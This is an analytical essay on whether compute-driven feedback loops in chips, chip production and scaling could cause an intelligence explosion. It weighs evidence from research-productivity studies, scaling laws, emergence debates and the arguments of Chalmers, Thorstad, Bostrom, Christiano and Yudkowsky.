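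Economists have since measured the diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers gives their productivity. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to achieve that doubling had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, which means that research productivity had fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

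Research productivity is falling across the whole economy, not just in chips. *Infinite Growth* (2022), drawing on the same research, reports that it halves every 13 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a comparison over a longer period by Bloom and his colleagues, in which the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology progressed at a roughly constant rate.

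This counts against Kurzweil's second loop. As he said, people put more resources into computing as it became more cost-effective, but for chip density, the extra resources only maintained the growth rate. His own measure was speed per dollar, which could have behaved differently. The finding also contradicts Moravec's picture of ordinary Moore's law, in which a constant number of people work at a steady pace.

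The 18-fold decline is much less damaging to Solomonoff's argument than it looks. At 6.8 per cent a year, it takes a little over forty years. In that time, chip density doubled about 21 times, a roughly two-million-fold rise. Spread evenly over those doublings, the 18-fold increase in difficulty comes to about 15 per cent per doubling. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, each doubling would make the next one take 15 per cent more work, but they would work twice as fast. The doubling times would then add up to 4.7 years instead of four.

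Forethought gets much the same ratio from historical data, and interprets it optimistically. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has coincided with about five doublings in the FLOP per second that a dollar buys. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, so 21 doublings of chip density also works out to about five per doubling of researchers. The 18-fold increase and the five doublings therefore reflect more or less the same history.

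AI systems doing research might do better than this history suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that around half of the loss usually attributed to duplicated work occurs because the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Copies of an AI system would all be as able as the original. Solomonoff went further and thought that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could communicate much better than separate people can.

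The past ratio might not last, though. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), physical limits and rising costs both affect Moore's law, and their effects are hard to separate. If some of the extra effort is needed because transistors are approaching the size of atoms, the next doubling could take far more than 15 per cent more work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the 18-fold increase with the possible effects of automating research. It says automation might raise output by far more than the growing difficulty reduces it, but leaves open whether a slowdown would come first. Judging by the chip record alone, automation should easily outpace the growing difficulty, provided that those 21 doublings required only research labour.

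### When research is not the only input

Ord notes that, besides research labour, Moore's law has needed growing amounts of capital, and that practical limits restrict how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially if it depends on a novel method. Solomonoff's equations include neither constraint. In them, money is used only to buy AI computers, and the factories that make better ones cost nothing and take no time to build.

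The need for equipment could weaken the feedback without stopping it. Forethought's five doublings come from doubling everything that goes into hardware research, including equipment. Suppose that labour accounts for half of the combined effect, and that extra thinking can partly make up for missing equipment. Doubling labour alone would then bring about two and a half doublings of FLOP per dollar, which is still more than enough for growth to accelerate. If substitution is still possible to the same degree, growth would stop accelerating only if labour's share fell below a fifth. Forethought accepts that counting only cognitive work will lower the figure of five, but thinks it will probably stay above one. This calculation fails if extra thinking can't replace equipment at all, because researchers would have to wait for laboratories however fast they thought.

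Fixed delays limit the speed-up more than increasingly difficult research does. The table below shows how many months each doubling would take in three imaginary cases. In the first, research is the only input and never gets harder. In the second, each doubling takes 15 per cent more work than the last. In the third, the work gets harder at the same rate, but manufacturing takes up six of the original 24 months and doesn't speed up.

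| Doubling | Research only | Research gets harder | Research gets harder, with six months of manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| 3rd | 6 | 7.9 | 12 |
| 4th | 3 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Eventually | infinite speed after 4 years | infinite speed after 4.7 years | a doubling every 6 months |

Harder research delays the singularity by about eight months, whereas a fixed six-month manufacturing time prevents it. Even so, computers in the third case would double in speed 12 times within ten years and become about 4,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times as fast at the old pace. But if manufacturing took a year, the doubling time could never fall below a year, so automating the research would at most double the pace of Moore's law.

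Chipmakers work on several future generations at once, so steady two-year doublings can hide how long these delays are. A technology that takes twenty years to develop can still arrive on schedule if somebody started on it twenty years ago. An AI researcher who starts today doesn't have that head start, and the new work will still have to go through the same pipeline.

### Better chips and more chips

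Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into ever better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter turns into computers of the same quality. Forethought's two hardware loops follow the same division.

In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the cognitive work of research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that use light to print circuits onto silicon. Better chips let AI developers train better models and run more copies of them, and those models then improve chips further. This loop can run without any change in the number of factories. In the chip-production loop, robots build and run the chip factories (fabs) and mine and transport the raw materials. More fabs make more chips for training AI that designs better robots, and those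 robots build more fabs.

Both loops are slow compared with training a new model, which takes about three months. These are Forethought's rough estimates of the delays, with Ord's for lithography:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting to print a new chip design in an existing fab | weeks |
| Bringing a new manufacturing technology into existing fabs | months |
| Printing as many AI chips as already exist | about 12 months |
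| Building a new fab | years |
| Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints today's finest chips | decades |

A new design is the quickest of these, because it can often go straight into production. An improvement from ASML takes longer, since someone has to build the new machines and install them in fabs first.

Even a chip that is designed quickly takes time to become a large part of the stock. Forethought gets its 12 months from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about that often. At that rate, the world's AI compute would double in a year with unimproved chips, and triple if every new chip were twice as good as the old ones. So doubling the quality of chips yields only 50 per cent more compute after the first year. In Yudkowsky's series, by contrast, all the researchers run at the new speed as soon as it is available. A developer could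 shorten the wait by putting a larger share of the new chips into its biggest training runs, but only by taking them away from other uses.

AI must also learn to do the work, and Forethought expects this to happen later for chips than for software. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI developers have little of it to train on. The tasks are also more varied than in software research, and checking a result often requires a physical experiment, which makes automated feedback harder to generate. In August 2026, Ord gives examples of AI already helping to build AI, and all of them are software: better optimisation algorithms, a faster way to multiply matrices, code for new systems, and experiments run automatically. He mentions better chip designs and chipmaking tools only as things that AI *could* produce.

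Forethought puts the chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate progress by itself at about 65 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the chip-production loop and about 90 per cent for software and both hardware loops together. It calls these estimates very rough. They apply only if AI has already automated all the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so they aren't forecasts that any of this will happen.

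The slowest loop gets the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That gives exponential growth even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. The main threat is that scarce raw materials become harder to extract, though Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. These odds are only for whether growth would accelerate, not for how fast it would be. If a set of robots and fabs took five years to copy itself, compute from this source would double every five years, which is slower than Moore's law.

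No one knows how far that time could shrink. Forethought notes that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day. This shows that physics permits some computing hardware to be copied very quickly, though it offers little help in building a chip factory. Forethought concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make.

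### Fast, slow or absent

A hardware loop fast enough to go from human speed to something like Solomonoff's infinity within a few years looks very unlikely. Chip factories would have to deliver each new generation in months, then weeks, then days, and the existing ones were not built to do that. AI could perhaps redesign them, but the slow factories would have to produce the redesigned ones.

The loop could also be nearly absent. AI might be bad at the parts of chip research that depend on experience and physical experiments. Or returns might collapse as transistors approach their limits. Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve only about another hundredfold within the current paradigm, or between six and seven doublings, and about a millionfold in all. A loop that takes a year or more to get going could use up much of the hundredfold improvement before it sped up much. Gains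 beyond that would depend on a new kind of chip, and probably on new factories to make it.

A slow loop that gathers speed seems more plausible than either. The strongest evidence in Solomonoff's favour is that the returns to hardware research have been high enough to far outweigh its growing difficulty. Waiting time is the main thing his equations omit, and it would slow the loop most at the start. In the most gradual of three scenarios that Forethought finds fairly plausible, advances in software and chip technology can't accelerate progress without growth in chip production too. AI advances at about its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, then speeds up until its doubling time is months or less. People would have years to notice such an explosion, because they would see the factories being built.

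## What does each further doubling of compute buy?

In Yudkowsky's series, the machines only get faster. The compute argument usually rests on the stronger claim that more compute also makes them more intelligent. Researchers have measured the rate of that gain in several ways.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and at 25 per cent its loss would be 1.39. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's compute, size and training data.

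Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, if the compute is spent as efficiently as possible, the loss follows

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. C_c is a constant, the amount of compute at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1. Its value depends on how the text is cut into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent gives the rate of return: each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, which lowers it by about 3.4 per cent. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude in compute.

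Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text, and recommended using most of it to make the model larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that the number of parameters and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

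Their formula for the loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited training. Together they make up the reducible error, which more compute can remove.

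Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong because the program that fitted them had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted new constants to them: E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its loss and limited training adds 0.132, for a total loss of 2.00. The same two terms are 0.081 and 0.075 for Chinchilla, for a total loss of 1.97.

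The three-term formula is still the field's default (*Skaling*, 2026), though researchers continue to propose changes to its form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ from one kind of experiment to another, so a scaling law summarizes measurements made under particular conditions and is not a universal theorem.

### How much compute it takes to halve the error

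With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If training compute grew fivefold every year, that increase would take between eight and nine years. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord reads the same ratio off Kaplan's graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. He cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that compute was growing fourfold a year, at which rate the halving would take ten years. Two further halvings would take a trillion times as much compute, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that by then it is "probably game over".

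This calculation is for the total loss, including the part that no amount of compute can remove. Kaplan's formula has no term for that part, although Kaplan and colleagues said that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that the rest of the loss, the reducible error, falls much faster. It is proportional to C^−0.155 with Hoffmann's constants and to C^−0.178 with the corrected ones, so halving it takes about 88 times the compute in the first case and 49 times in the second. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes between two and three years. Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan's low exponent to the missing term, the small size of the models, and a method of counting parameters that distorts the results for small models.

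The same progress looks much smaller when measured by total loss than by reducible error. If someone trained a successor to Chinchilla with a million times the compute, and the corrected formula held that far, the reducible error would fall by 92 per cent, but the total loss would fall only from 1.97 to 1.83. Ord argues that the Chinchilla results make scaling look even worse than Kaplan's do, because the total loss falls more slowly than a power law. But the curve would also flatten if some of the loss were impossible to remove, so the flattening is rather weak evidence that compute is losing its effect on the rest.

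Even for the reducible error, the returns diminish steeply. Ord points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By Pearce and Song's figures, an increase of that size roughly halves the reducible error. Ord also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, but he notes that this only changes the constant in front of the formula. If the exponent stays the same, each further halving still multiplies the compute needed by the same factor.

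### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning and on reasoning before answering. After a model has learned from text (pretraining), it attempts problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Developers also let the finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute for every question.

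When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published one chart for reinforcement learning and one for compute used at answering time. In both charts, the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for high-school students rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of compute. Ord estimates that a hundred times as much compute at answering time raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, or about nine percentage points per doubling. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or about five points per doubling. Neither trend can continue past 100 per cent, and both are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

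At first, developers could still scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9 per cent to the total. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought that the leading laboratories were close to this point. He estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, and concluded that developers had nearly exhausted this way of turning compute into capability.

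I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

 It rests on a handful of charts, mostly from one company, and a better method of reinforcement learning could change the rate of return.

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer answers every time the model gives one. Ord adds that longer answers give a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent.

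### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Steep diminishing returns also appear outside language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The per-doubling figures below follow from their results.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain from each doubling | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
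|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | error 0.33°F smaller | 0.10°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil drilling (BP) | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 13 points | 85% | 33 |

In each field, performance improved by a fixed amount each time compute was multiplied by a fixed factor. Chess performance is measured in Elo, which is itself a logarithmic scale. Chess programs used about 38 per cent more compute each year, which by this estimate should have added 34 Elo points a year, and they gained 37.6.

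The reason is easy to see in some of these fields. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, a chess program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider a million. Each extra move takes ten times the work. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

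The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five models, including AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which also introduced new methods. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or unreliable. The figure for the remaining company, BP, includes a correction for good wells getting harder to find.

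Algorithms improved over the same decades, and an estimate fitted on compute alone includes the effect of anything else that improved in step with compute. Thompson and colleagues argue that experiments within each field show that more compute does cause better results, but they accept that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use it. The return to compute alone could therefore be even lower than the table suggests.

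They also tried a power law, as Kaplan did, and got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. It fits most of the records about as well as the straight line does, so there is little doubt that the returns diminish, but we can't tell from the data exactly how.

### Can small gains have large effects?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

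*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent machine. Naam's more careful version is that a fixed amount of compute yields less and less improvement. Gwern accepts that this may be true, but asks why the amount of compute should be fixed. An AI that can get more compute can keep improving as long as the returns stay positive.

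Gwern's other reply is that a small gain in ability can have a large effect. An investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can eventually make a fortune. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358. The program would be expected to win about 94 per cent of its games against him, but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Thompson and colleagues estimate that gaining those 476 points would take about a hundred times the compute.

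Gwern makes a similar point about animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, yet human intelligence has had an enormous effect on the planet.

These examples show that small gains don't always have small consequences. But several of them are contests, in which a slight advantage over a rival can win everything. If every rival's compute grows at the same rate, nobody gains an advantage. And a researcher trying to design a better chip or algorithm is limited mainly by the difficulty of the problem, which being slightly better than someone else doesn't reduce. Hutter also suggests that a tiny difference in intelligence might decide which agents survive, as a split second can decide a race, but he admits that the analogy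 is weak.

A better reason to doubt Naam's conclusion is that usefulness can rise by a larger percentage than error falls. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 1 per cent lower than Gopher's, but it improved on Gopher's score by more than 7 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Similarly, in a task that a single mistake would ruin, a system with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the chance of a mistake raises that to 138 steps.

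Whether this makes up for the cost depends on how much the longer task is worth. A contributor to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* points out that if human workers earn a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, and so can't pay for more than twice the compute. The contributor thinks this is too simple, and asks whether anyone has evidence of how a model's value changes with its capabilities. Ord thinks financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures, perhaps fast enough to give increasing returns to investment.

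The value of extra compute could also jump suddenly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* considers spending $100,000 instead of $100 to answer a question. That is about ten doublings of compute, which might add little to an average score. But the extra money could be very well spent if the expensive answer solves an open research problem and the cheap one doesn't.

### Speed and intelligence

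Extra compute can be useful without making a model more intelligent. It can run more copies of the model, or run them faster, and neither depends on a scaling law. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and asks who would notice one.

Hutter imagines a virtual world populated by intelligent programs. If extra compute speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the programs speed up until they are too fast to follow. For a while, these observers could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually, Hutter thinks, the activity might look like random noise to them. Nobody inside or outside would have clearly seen an intelligence explosion, even though compute had grown explosively.

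If only the programs speed up, however, they have more time to think between observations. They should therefore make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from the same information. An AI researcher waiting for a chip factory is in this position. If the extra compute goes into a larger population instead, no individual becomes faster or more intelligent. The society might still produce inventions more quickly, and could perhaps count as more intelligent as a whole. Hutter doubts that it would be more intelligent, since he sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions.

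Whether this counts as intelligence may not matter much for the feedback loop, since Yudkowsky's researchers only had to get faster. So poor returns to training don't stop the loop by themselves, but they do weaken the version of the argument in which each increase in compute produces a much cleverer machine.

### Compute without feedback

Suppose that AI systems gave no help in making better chips or software, and that compute still grew fivefold a year. The reducible error would fall by about 25 per cent a year, based on the corrected Chinchilla constants. A chess program that followed Thompson and colleagues' trend line would gain about 170 Elo points a year. Progress would be steady and quite fast, but nothing would make it accelerate.

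If the price of computation halved every two years, spending would still have to rise about 3.5-fold each year, and after five years it would be about 550 times as high. If spending then stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as its price fell, and the chess program's yearly gain would drop to about 36 points.

Ord describes this as progress that is impressive over time but poor for the resources it uses. He thinks developers have been willing to pay because they started with a lot of room to increase their spending, and because a system that could do much of the world's work would be enormously valuable. They may also hope that, before the money runs out, scaling will produce systems that can improve themselves.

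## Is there an amount of compute at which something new begins?

Developers who hope that scaling will produce self-improving machines are hoping for a threshold amount of compute, because a smooth scaling curve doesn't show where self-improvement would start. Forecasters have proposed several candidates, the oldest being the computing power of the human brain.

### Matching the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec used the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so replacing the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers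 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the signals passing between neurons. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons), each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds, and a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate each signal, then matching the brain takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method uses the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, which gives an upper limit of about 10^21 FLOP per second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21.

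Copying the brain in detail would take much more. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the firing of individual neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second, and that including the cells' metabolism would take about 10^25.

The fastest supercomputers passed 10^14 FLOP per second in 2005, 10^15 in 2008 and 10^18 in 2022. None of these milestones set off anything new. (ChatGPT also came out in 2022, but it had no connection to that machine.) One reason is that these figures are estimates of the compute needed to run a brain, whereas what a model can do depends largely on its training. At 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years of human life come to about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 is about twenty times that, so AI has passed this version of the threshold too. You could also count evolution as part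 of our training. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that this would raise the total to roughly 10^41 FLOP.

A more basic reason is that a figure for the brain is only an estimate of how much compute would be enough for someone who already had the right program. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, judged that software was the biggest bottleneck on the way to human-level AI, and that extrapolating hardware trends was therefore a poor guide. He had in mind forecasts such as Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021.

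Even a working copy of a brain might not lead to more intelligent systems. Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible, since beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. He thinks emulation could still help indirectly, for example if emulated researchers on fast hardware found a better method.

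### Abilities that appear suddenly

A threshold might instead show up in the models themselves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their accuracy rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Every model trained with less than about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

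These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, and they can change. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored close to chance, while a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters and slightly less training compute did better than chance. Better data or a better design apparently lowered the compute required.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how people score the models. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time will score 0.6 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The model has improved steadily, but on a graph the ability seems to appear suddenly. More than 92 per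 cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact matching and multiple choice. With metrics that give partial credit, the curves became smooth. Schaeffer and his colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

This explains much of the evidence, though perhaps less than the word "mirage" implies. If you need a sum to be right, nine correct digits out of ten are no use, so the harsh metric measures what you care about. Later work has also found jumps that partial credit doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed near chance until the loss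 fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and smoother metrics gave the same result. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. They could use the size of that shift to predict the scale at which the ability would appear without the extra training, in some cases for models with up to four times as much compute.

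So some of the jumps are real, and forecasters can predict at least some of them. Thorstad accepts that emergence is real, but says nobody has yet explained why it would give an intelligence explosion a non-trivial probability. That seems mostly right to me. AI research draws on many abilities, and if they arrive at different amounts of compute, overall research ability should rise fairly smoothly. The exception would be a single ability that all the others depend on, such as noticing one's own mistakes during a long project.

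### Apes and people

The human brain is probably the best example of a small change with very large effects. It is three to four times the volume of a chimpanzee's brain and has much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that this is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, because natural selection produced humans from an ape-like ancestor in a few million years, without needing a vastly larger brain or ever longer periods for each further gain. If machine intelligence follows a similar pattern, a modest increase in compute could take it from roughly chimpanzee level to a level that would transform the world.

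Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that natural selection made chimpanzees good at surviving and reproducing, not at developing technology. They could probably have become much better at using tools and passing on knowledge if selection had favoured these abilities. When it began to favour them in our ancestors, easy gains were available. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go. Christiano therefore expects machines that are mediocre at improving AI to come before machines that are great at it. He thinks world economic output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year.

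Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that developers search so thoroughly, and thought that an important method might work badly or not at all until someone had combined all its parts. They also estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky said at least 16, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer on that one question, but fast progress in mathematics could come from a steep trend as easily as from a jump.

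Human history also fits poorly with the idea that the threshold is a matter of brain size. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time without farming or science. Accumulated knowledge and larger populations probably did as much as brain size to set off the later growth. Language models learn from that knowledge from the start, so they may already have had much of the benefit.

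### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave Good's reasoning a more exact form, in which compute plays no direct part. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

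1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, within decades.

All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to. Chalmers bases the first premise on the possibility of emulating a brain and on evolution having produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, such as machine learning.

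The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can design a successor that is at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. Chalmers suggests, as an example, that AI++ might mean 100 times human intelligence. At 10 per cent per generation, that would take 49 generations. But if the gain started at 10 per cent and halved with each generation, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent.

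The thesis only needs to hold for one class of systems and for enough generations, not for every possible machine or forever. Intelligence may have no single measure, but the thesis can instead be about any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, as long as other abilities that people care about rise along with it.

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He observes that the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's led to the computer and the average person's to "nothing of importance". He concedes that diminishing returns may be the most serious of the structural obstacles. Even if returns do diminish, he thinks a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

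Two years later, the journal that published the paper printed 26 commentaries on it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument might largely depend on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so McDermott must explain why the steps would not continue.

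The reply also includes a parody that a teacher put to him in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Since training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limits. Machine design may well differ in both respects, but Good's wording gives no reason to think so.

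### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the growth that Chalmers's third premise requires, a thesis the commentators had passed over. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, which leaves Chalmers's first premise largely unchallenged. He thinks such a bold claim about growth starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

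Good ideas become harder to find in other fields besides chipmaking. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves rather than the people working on them, so it will remain even if machines do the work.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Physical limits will rule out some improvements, as they have for transistors. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad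 cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential increases in compute produced roughly linear gains, and he challenges his opponents to name a plausible metric of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

He makes two objections to Chalmers in particular. First, the Turing example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it provides little evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems, and the machines Turing designed arguably had no design capacity at all.

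Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the rate at which intelligence changes as design effort, weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is. In one of Bostrom's models, effort rises with the machine's intelligence while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and that doubling hardware capacity did not double intelligence.

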